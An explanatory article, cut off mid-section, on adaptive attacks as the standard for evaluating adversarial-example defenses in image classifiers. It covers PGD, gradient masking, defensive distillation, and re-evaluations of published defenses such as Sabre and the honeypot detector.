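# Adaptive attacks as the standard for evaluating adversarial defenses

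## What is an adversarial defense, and how is it measured?

An adversarial defense is a model, training method or added component meant to keep a machine-learning system correct while someone is trying to make it fail. The attacker's usual tool is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after producing such an input for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Researchers have since proposed many defenses, but most failed when someone seriously tried to break them. The field therefore expects researchers to test a defense with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of how that defense works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call this the de facto standard.

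The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to the photograph, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as given in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

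Random noise harms a classifier much less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large brought its accuracy to zero.

### How small is a small change?

A computer stores a color image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The attacker's change, or perturbation, is then a list δ of differences, one per value, and a norm measures its size:

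$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p approaches infinity, the largest difference dominates the sum, so the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ0 norm, which is not technically a norm, counts how many values changed.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32×32 color images in ten classes, the usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to 8 on the original 0–255 scale, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128.

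The budget is a crude proxy for whether a changed input looks the same to a person. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that norm limits match real threats poorly, but keeps them because a precise limit makes a claim of robustness testable. The norm and budget are part of the threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker the defense is meant to withstand.

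### What does an attack maximize?

A classifier computes one score per class, the logit, and answers with the class whose logit is highest. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class $y$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

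An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class, as when Szegedy and colleagues made a network label unrelated photographs "ostrich". Targeted attacks are harder, so succeeding at one is a stronger result for an attacker, while resisting untargeted attacks is a stronger result for a defender. An untargeted success can mean little when the classes are similar. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because its classes include dog breeds, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a minor error.

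Most attacks raise the loss by following its gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each input value. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss; in effect the attacker climbs.) For an ℓ∞ budget each step is

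$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here B is the set of inputs within ε of the original, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves by the same amount, up or down. The projection brings the result back inside B by clipping each value separately in the ℓ∞ case. PGD normally starts from a random point in B, and careful evaluators repeat it from several such points.

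The two-pixel image x = (0.60, 0.50), whose true class is A, illustrates the attack. The logit of class A is $z_A = 4x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.9$ and the logit of class B is always 0, so the classifier predicts A whenever $z_A$ is positive. At the start, $z_A$ = 2.4 − 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.5, so the classifier correctly predicts A. The attack uses ε = 0.10 and α = 0.07, and starts from the image itself to keep the numbers simple.

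The gradient of the loss is $-(1 - p_A)$ times the weights (4, −2), or (−1.51, 0.76). The attack uses only the signs, so it lowers the first pixel and raises the second. Step one gives (0.53, 0.57), which reduces $z_A$ to 0.08, but the classifier still outputs A. The signs have not changed, so step two moves to (0.46, 0.64). That is outside the budget, which limits the first pixel to 0.50–0.70 and the second to 0.40–0.60. Clipping gives (0.50, 0.60), which the classifier labels B.

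| | Pixels | Logit of A | Probability of A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| After step 1 | (0.53, 0.57) | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| After step 2 | (0.50, 0.60) | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

PGD has a weaker forerunner, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, with which Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda. It computes the gradient once and moves every value by the whole budget:

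$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

On the two-pixel classifier, FGSM reaches (0.50, 0.60) in one step because the slopes of a linear model keep the same signs everywhere. In a deep network, the slopes change from point to point, so one large step may not increase the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast, not to find the best perturbation. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators never to rely on it alone.

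### Why robust accuracy is only ever an estimate

Two percentages summarize a defense. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst change the budget allows. Evaluators need both, since a defense that ruins ordinary performance may not be worth having. The corresponding quantity in terms of loss is the worst-case loss, averaged over inputs x and labels y drawn from the data:

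$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x'), y)\Big]$$

For a linear model, we can solve the inner maximum by hand. The worst perturbation lowers $z_A$ by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.10 × 6 = 0.6. This gives a loss of log(1 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.74, which is exactly the value PGD reached.

Deep networks offer no such formula, and there are too many possible images to check them all. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which makes roughly 10^3780 candidate images. Nobody expects to find a fast method that works in general, either. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within the budget is NP-complete. NP-complete problems have no known algorithm that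 stays fast as they grow. Approximation can be just as hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, for ℓ1 budgets, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough estimate of the smallest successful change unless P = NP.

These theorems describe the worst case, and a particular network may be easier to verify. Exact verification could still be slow in practice. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reported that Reluplex, an exact verification program, could take several hours to check one example on a network with five inputs and 300 neurons.

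Evaluators run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack does not prove that it is, because some other allowed image might have worked. The share of inputs that survive is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

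The gap between estimated and true robustness can be small or very large. On small networks, Marro and Lombardi compared a pool of seven attacks with exact solutions and found that the attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by only 2 to 5% on average. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger gap in a defense with 88.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The defense's accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced as a minimum test. Accuracy was 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps and about 11% under attacks tailored to the defense. Because the sample was only 100 images, sampling error could shift each figure by five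 or even ten points, but it cannot explain the 50-point difference between AutoAttack and the tailored attacks.

The bound holds only if the attack stays within the budget. An earlier version of the same evaluation gave incorrect results because a bug allowed perturbations ten times too large.

A lower bound on a model's robustness requires a certificate, a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's output. According to Carlini and colleagues, the available proof techniques often work only on networks designed for them, and the robustness these techniques could certify in 2019 was far below what the best unproven defenses appeared to have.

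### Kinds of defense, and what the attacker can see

Most defenses without a certificate use one or more of a few techniques. Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Input preprocessing cleans the image before classification, for instance by removing noise, in the hope that this also removes the perturbation. A detector rejects inputs it classifies as adversarial. An ensemble combines several predictions, on the theory that one perturbation will not corrupt them all. Randomization changes the input or the network randomly on each run, so that the attacker cannot know the exact computation in advance. Many proposals combine these techniques. For example, the defense that Zhang and colleagues broke feeds the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and pools predictions from several of the network's layers.

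How hard a defense is to attack also depends on the attacker's access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's code and weights and full knowledge of the defense. For a randomized defense, however, Athalye and colleagues withhold the random draws made at test time. PGD and FGSM need white-box access because they compute gradients through the model. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be just the predicted label.

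Hiding a model's internals gives less protection than it seems to. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to query a remote model, train a substitute network on the labels it returns, and compute adversarial examples on the substitute. The attack depends on adversarial examples transferring from one model to another, which they often do. The attackers tested it on a commercially hosted digit classifier. They could see only the labels it returned, but it misclassified 84% of the images they made this way.

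### Gradient masking

A defense can defeat PGD without making the model more robust. It can do this through gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel classifier by 1,000 changes none of its answers, and (0.50, 0.60) still fools it. At the original image, however, $z_A$ becomes 500, the probability of A rounds to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic, and the factor $1 - p_A$ in the gradient becomes exactly zero. PGD started from that image never moves, so the evaluator records the input as robust. Croce and Hein found this fault in a published CIFAR-10 model. Its gradients were zero at almost every coordinate, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

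Masking is often unintentional. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that a model trained only against a single-step attack such as FGSM can reach low training loss by making that attack produce weak perturbations. Stronger perturbations still exist within the same budget, but FGSM no longer finds them.

Attacking through a substitute model can show whether a defense removes adversarial examples or only keeps gradient-based attacks from finding them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. The defense withstood FGSM run directly on the defended network, but not perturbations computed on an undefended substitute and carried over. An attacker who could see only labels did better than one with the full model, so the defended network still had adversarial examples that its own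 gradients had failed to lead to.

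## What makes an attack adaptive?

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker designs after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how the defense works and any algorithm the threat model allows. The attacker goes second because a defense has to withstand future attacks as well as the ones its designers knew about.

Based on the definition, Carlini and colleagues say that once a defense is defined, its evaluators should ask which attacks could possibly defeat it, and then show that all of them fail. The term "adaptive attack" comes from computer security, where it means any attack that adapts to what the defender has done. For this usage, Carlini and colleagues cite Herley and van Oorschot (2017) and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017).

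Researchers had been classifying attackers by what they know for some years before that. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013) describes an attacker with perfect knowledge, including the trained model, and one with limited knowledge who must work from data gathered elsewhere, such as intercepted network traffic or a separate collection of emails. Both must keep each altered input within a maximum distance of the original, as in today's threat models.

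### Access and adaptation

How much an attacker knows about a defense is a separate question from whether the attack is adaptive. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker that show the difference. The zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but does not know that there is a detector. The perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector and all its parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its designers trained it, but does not have its parameters. This attacker can still adapt by training a copy of the detector on similar data, creating adversarial examples that fool the copy, and using them against the real system.

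One of the ten detectors, by Gong and colleagues, was a second neural network trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of adversarial images when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into one eleven-class function, with ten classes for the digits and one for "adversarial", and ran the same attack algorithm on it. This adaptive attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier.

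Some later papers cited the zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the defense, as a legitimate threat model. Carlini and colleagues reject this because resisting such an attacker is a bare minimum, and because Carlini and Wagner had included the case only to show that some detectors failed even against this attacker.

An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how the defense works, so having the weights is not enough to make an attack adaptive. PGD uses the weights only to compute gradients, which a defense can mask. An evaluator who runs PGD with its default settings on a defense that masks gradients has full access to the defense but has not adapted the attack to it.

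Suppose a defender rounds the two-pixel classifier's logit, $z_A = 4x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.9$, to the nearest 0.01. The logit is 0.50 for the image (0.60, 0.50). Rounding makes the logit change in small steps, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of the gradient, which is zero, so the image does not change. Starting from a random point rarely helps, since only about one in seventy points within the budget already gets the label B.

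The rounding provides almost no protection because it moves the logit by at most 0.005, while the worst image in the budget, (0.50, 0.60), has a logit of −0.10. An attacker who knows about the rounding can remove it from a private copy of the model, run PGD on that copy, and in two steps reach (0.50, 0.60), which the rounded classifier labels B.

An attacker who sees only the rounded logit can do the same. Usually the attacker changes one pixel slightly, measures how much the logit moves, and calculates the slope. The right size for the pixel change depends on the rounding.

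| | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | Runs PGD through the rounding. The gradient is zero and the image never changes. | Runs PGD on the logit before rounding. The label becomes B after two steps. |
| **Black-box** | Changes each pixel by 0.001. The score stays at 0.50, so both slopes appear to be zero. | Changes each pixel by 0.01. The score moves to 0.54 or 0.48, which gives the true slopes of 4 and −2. The label becomes B after two steps. |

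The black-box attacker who adapted beats the white-box attacker who did not. Something similar happened with thermometer encoding, a published defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000). Ordinary gradient descent cannot handle such inputs, so the designers built their own white-box attack. When they combined the encoding with adversarial training, the model kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack. Adversarial examples made on a different model, without access to the defended one, lowered accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then smoothed the encoding's jumps when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%.

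The designers' attack was adaptive in the sense that they had built it for this defense, but it was weak. Tailoring an attack to a defense doesn't guarantee that the attack is strong.

An attacker with white-box access does not have to use gradients. Tramèr and colleagues found that black-box attacks are sometimes the better choice even then, because they can work when the loss is hard to differentiate.

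### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was a serious proposal with a weakness much like the rounded classifier's. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, started from a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature pulls the probabilities closer together. They trained a first network at a high temperature and recorded its probabilities for every training image, so that a badly written seven might count as 60% a seven and 40% a one. They then trained a second network of the same design on those probabilities, at the same temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 when that network went into use. They expected the second network to be smoother than an ordinary one, so that a small change to the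 image would change its output less.

Papernot and colleagues used an existing attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, capped it at 112 pixels, and made 900 attempts on each network. With T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The average size of the gradients was below 10^−40 on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undefended network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of smoothness.

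They did consider an attacker who knew about the defense, but argued that existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model, so "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also stopped FGSM, another existing attack.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the pixel attack had failed. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. After training, the softmax stops dividing the logits by 100, so the gradient usually rounds to zero, as in the two-pixel classifier with its logits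 multiplied by 1,000.

The pixel attack can also be run on the logits directly, which avoids the vanishing gradient, but it then fails because it treats changes in all logits as equally important. It will reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even when that class still has no chance of being predicted. The attack works on ordinary networks despite this flaw, but not when the logits are 100 times larger.

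Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack mainly by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax and following the gradient of the resulting probabilities. This restored the gradient and left very unlikely classes with little influence. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against the network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack caused the network to output the wrong digit they had chosen on 96.4% of images, changing 36 of the 784 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. They warned that this comparison was not quite fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gave no sign that distillation helped.

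A month later they published three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. All three reached the chosen class on every image, with or without distillation. This success rate ignores how much each image had to be changed, so the size of the changes is more informative. With distillation, the average ℓ2 change for a randomly chosen target class rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that distillation added "almost no value". The temperature experiment is better evidence against the defense. Papernot and colleagues had found that raising the temperature T made attacks fail more often, but with a stronger attack on MNIST, the distance to the nearest adversarial example found had almost no correlation with T (−0.05).

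Understanding the fault was not enough to fix every attack. Carlini and Wagner tried dividing the logits by T before running FGSM, but distillation still stopped the attack, and they could not explain why.

An attacker can also beat distillation without knowing anything about the defense, by building adversarial examples on an undefended substitute network. Carlini and Wagner found that their examples transferred reliably to a distilled network once the wrong class led by 40 in the logits, while transfer between two ordinary networks required a lead of 20. Adaptation therefore matters most for interpreting failed attacks, since an attack that ignores the defense may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

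### Why a new defense needs a new attack

In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could evade defensive distillation, and they proposed a variant to fix it. Because the variant is a different defense, it may withstand the attack that broke the original either because it is robust or only because the attack exploited a detail that the variant changed.

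So an attack is adaptive only with respect to a particular defense. Dividing the logits by a constant is the right response to defensive distillation, but it does nothing to the rounded classifier, whose logits still form flat steps after the division. Likewise, deleting the rounding does not help against a network whose logits are too large. An evaluator who uses either trick on the other defense is running a non-adaptive attack, even though the trick broke the first one. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often made this mistake, reusing an attack that had defeated an earlier defense and calling it adaptive without asking what needed to change for their own defense.

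An adaptive attack can use existing techniques. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they studied with techniques already in the literature. For each defense, they analyzed why it might still be vulnerable, then chose and adjusted a technique accordingly.

The same reasoning applies when designers change their own defense after testing it. Suppose the defender of the two-pixel classifier learns about the adapted black-box attack and starts rounding the logit to the nearest 0.1. Changing a pixel by 0.01 now moves the logit too little to change the rounded value, so the attack fails. A defender who reran the same attack would report a large improvement. An attacker who knew about the new rounding would change each pixel by 0.05, recover the slopes, and fool the classifier with the same image as before.

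Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, which researchers hold back until a model is finished. If they keep adjusting the model to improve its test score, that score no longer predicts its performance on new data. Similarly, designers who repeatedly patch a defense against one attack fit the defense to that attack. Designers can attack and patch as often as they like during development, but the evaluation they report has to include an attack designed against the final version.

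## Why did weak evaluations keep being published?

In 2017, hardly anyone who published a defense had tested it with an attack designed against it. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about a third of defenses had been tested this way in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. New defenses still failed, because the adaptive attacks their designers ran were often too weak to find existing adversarial examples.

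### The studies of 2017 and 2018

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Three of the detectors were extra neural networks. Three used principal component analysis, a statistical method that separates the patterns in which images vary a lot from those in which they hardly vary. The rest relied on other statistical tests, blurring the image, or randomness inside the network.

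Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than their designers believed, even against an attack not designed to evade them. One, by Metzen and colleagues, caught 99% of adversarial images made with simple attacks such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Another detector worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and attacks change them. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the detector could not distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones.

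Carlini and Wagner then attacked each detector with full knowledge of it. Five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The hardest detector to beat switched off random parts of the network and rejected images whose predictions varied too much from run to run. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from their first adaptive attack. They found that their algorithm had trouble optimizing the loss, so they rewrote the loss and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times larger than for an unprotected network, though they were still too small to see. They called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the detector worked fairly well.

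A year later, Athalye and colleagues re-tested defenses from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They covered all nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, leaving out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Seven of the nine defenses depended on masked gradients. They broke six completely and one partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

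Several of the designers had considered a stronger attack and either failed to make it work or decided that it was impractical.

| Defense | What its designers did about stronger attacks | Accuracy they reported | Accuracy on re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | Built their own white-box attack | 50% | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | Tried white-box attacks, which failed | Over 60% | 0% |
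| Random resizing and padding | Attacked a few fixed random patterns and called a larger attack computationally impossible | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which replaces the image with a more typical one nearby | Dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult and costly | 46% | 9% |

The rows cover different datasets and budgets, so only the two accuracies within a row are comparable. Another defense switches off neurons at random. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each one, reduced the defense's accuracy to zero.

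### From no adaptive attack to a poor one

Tramèr and colleagues take their 2017 and 2018 figures from these two studies, so the rise in adaptive testing is measured on small groups of papers, not the whole field. The figures also depend on what counts as adaptive. Athalye and colleagues write that all nine papers they examined argued for robustness to adaptive white-box attacks, well above the third that Tramèr and colleagues report.

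In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues weakened thirteen more published defenses, even though the designers of nearly all of them had tried an adaptive attack. They suspect that earlier re-evaluations were partly to blame for these weak evaluations. Those papers usually showed only the final, successful attack, without explaining how it was found or what had failed first. A designer could copy the attack but could not learn from the paper how to build a new one. Tramèr and colleagues offer no direct evidence for this guess, but it fits their observation that designers tended to reuse old attacks on new defenses.

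Some designers also used "adaptive attack" to mean something else. Diallo and Patras presented a defense called Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer-security conference, and wrote that it was almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that they had run no attack designed against Sabre. They replied that they had understood an adaptive attack to be one that picks the most suitable attack for each input, possibly from several options, and that designing a new attack against Sabre was outside the scope of the paper. By their definition, a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack can be adaptive, and designers never have to consider how an attacker would respond to the defense.

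### Are designers too easy on their own work?

Researchers who have spent months building a defense must then try their hardest to break it. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to assume the defense works, especially once the standard attacks have failed. They add that mistakes in security evaluations are very hard to catch, because attacks often fail through errors the evaluator could have corrected. A bug in most experiments makes the results worse, which prompts the researcher to look for it, but a bug in an attack makes the defense look better, so the defense's designer has little reason to look.

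The honeypot defense comes close to a controlled test of this explanation. Shan and colleagues proposed it at the 2020 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. They give the network a backdoor by training it to misclassify any image that contains a fixed pattern. Ordinary attack algorithms then tend to find perturbations that produce activity inside the network similar to what the pattern produces. The defense records the backdoor's typical activity, called its signature, and rejects any image whose activity is too close to it.

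They measured the detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against earlier attacks. The AUC was 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, even when those attacks could make changes 6.3 times larger than the budget.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, began with a loss that Shan and colleagues had already tried, a weighted sum of two goals: fooling the classifier and keeping the activity unlike the signature. When he used it, the AUC fell to 0.46 within the original budget. He then had the attack work on one goal at a time, evading the detector whenever the classifier was already fooled and fooling the classifier whenever it was not. The AUC fell to 0.02, so the detector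 nearly always rated the adversarial images as less suspicious than the ordinary ones. He also did not need the signature, since averaging the activity that ordinary adversarial examples produce gives a good estimate of it.

The designers and Carlini, an outsider, used the same formula on the same defense, but only Carlini's attack worked. The designers may have been less motivated or less skilled, or their code may have had a bug. Carlini set the weight by hand, finding 5 too small and 10 too large, and could not explain why the designers' version had failed. The case shows that who runs an attack can matter as much as which attack they use, but it doesn't show that designers try less hard to break their own defenses.

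Some designers test their own work well. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that Mądry and his co-authors claimed for their defense, and note that Mądry's team had run all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye's team recommends. Shan and colleagues were also open to criticism. They gave Carlini early access to their code and, after his attack, added more randomness and more layers before the final paper came out. Carlini says these changes stop his attack, but he did not test the new version, so his result applies only to the original.

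### Many attacks that fail together

A results table with five or ten attacks looks more thorough than a table with two, even if the attacks work in nearly the same way and so fail for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues give the example of PGD and an older method, which differ only in whether the attack starts from a random point. They advise evaluators to show a few different attacks, each tuned to the defense, instead of a large table of similar ones.

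Sabre's evaluation had the kind of table that researchers have warned about. Sabre filters noise out of the input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Diallo and Patras tested it with FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD for randomized defenses, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and AutoAttack. They reported that the best attacks succeeded on only 11% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 8/255, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense.

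The first four of these attacks all follow the gradient, but the evaluation code replaced the filter's gradient with a crude estimate that treats the filter as if it left its input unchanged. This trick helps when a component has no usable gradient, but Sabre's filter had one. Carlini removed the replacement by changing one line, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras then released three revised versions, and Carlini broke each of them.

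| Release | Why PGD failed | What Carlini changed | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The code used a poor estimate of the filter's gradient | Used the true gradient | 0% |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Ignored the rounding when computing gradients | 0%, on a model he trained himself |
| Third | Another rounding step made the gradient zero | Removed the rounding during the attack and restored it for the test | 0% |
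| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100%, for unknown reasons | Stepped in the opposite direction | 4% |

The second release did better on MNIST, where the attack succeeded on only 21% of images. But that version rounded every pixel to black or white, and researchers had already reported in 2017 that such rounding alone limits attacks to a 13% success rate. Diallo and Patras also haven't confirmed the 4% figure for the fourth release. Carlini sent them the adversarial examples, and he says they were unwilling to check them.

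According to Carlini, Diallo and Patras first told him that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre that they had mistakenly left out of the code. They later released a version without rounding and said it matched their original experiments. The two statements cannot both be true, and running the last version did not reproduce the published results.

### Could the reviewers have noticed?

Two numbers in the Sabre paper were clearly impossible, so reviewers could have caught them just by reading it. The bad gradient in Sabre was visible only in the code, which conference reviewers may never run, so missing it was excusable.

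On a set of spoken commands, the defended model classified 83.6% of unmodified recordings correctly and 95.4% after seven steps of PGD. Diallo and Patras explained that ordinary recordings also contain noise and that their filter has a stronger effect when there is more of it. Even if this is right, 95.4% cannot be the model's robust accuracy. An attacker can leave a recording unchanged, so accuracy under the worst allowed change cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 83.6%.

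Diallo and Patras also reported about 93% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same solid gray, and no classifier can do better than guessing on those images. They accepted this argument but replied that an attack isn't guaranteed to find such changes. That reply conceded that the 93% measured how well the attack worked and was little evidence about the defense.

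To make his point about reviewers, Carlini gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, a screenshot of the paper and the 2019 checklist he wrote with colleagues. The model identified both problems. He had told it which paragraph or figure to look at, so the exercise is weak evidence about whether a model could review a paper unaided. But it does show that someone with the checklist could see that something was wrong without any code. Diallo and Patras objected that language models invent facts and should not judge research. Carlini says he checked both answers, and the arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

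Carlini thinks reviewers prefer bold claims because near-perfect robustness is more exciting than a gain of a few points. That sounds plausible, and he says Sabre was the second defense in two years that the same conference accepted despite clear signs of a flawed evaluation. But two papers can't establish a preference. That would require knowing how many modest, well-tested defenses the same reviewers rejected.

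### Code, time and outside checks

Missing code was an obstacle at first. Designers had not released code for seven of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study, even when asked, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those detectors from the papers. Complete code was available for four of the nine ICLR papers in 2018. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defenses for that study took five times as long as attacking them.

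By 2020 Tramèr and colleagues could get code for all thirteen defenses they studied, either from the web or by asking, which made outside checks easier. Carlini recorded his screen while he attacked the honeypot defense, and he took two and a half hours to go from first looking at the code to the final break. He says this is a normal amount of time and that the attacks on the thirteen defenses took about as long. He broke the third release of Sabre on the day it came out.

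Weak evaluations continued to appear after designers began sharing code, so secrecy cannot be the main reason for the later ones. The time an attack takes also explains little, at least for an expert. Carlini's two and a half hours is short compared with the time needed to invent a defense and write a paper about it. But he had been breaking defenses for four years by then, and a reviewer or a newcomer to the field might need far longer or never succeed.

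Such experts seem to be scarce. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-evaluating earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. The ratio somewhat understates how much checking happens, since one re-evaluation can cover many defenses, and the studies of 2017, 2018 and 2020 covered 32 between them. But Carlini was an author of all three, as well as of the honeypot and Sabre papers. A field that depends this heavily on one person will leave many defenses unchecked, so there is a fair chance that nobody will ever publish a correction to a weak evaluation.

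### When the attack is wrong

Re-evaluations can contain bugs too. The best-documented case concerns the multi-resolution defense that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (August 2024) and Zhang and colleagues later re-evaluated. With light adversarial training added, the defense had a reported accuracy under AutoAttack of about 78% on CIFAR-10 and 51% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes, and both figures would have been records.

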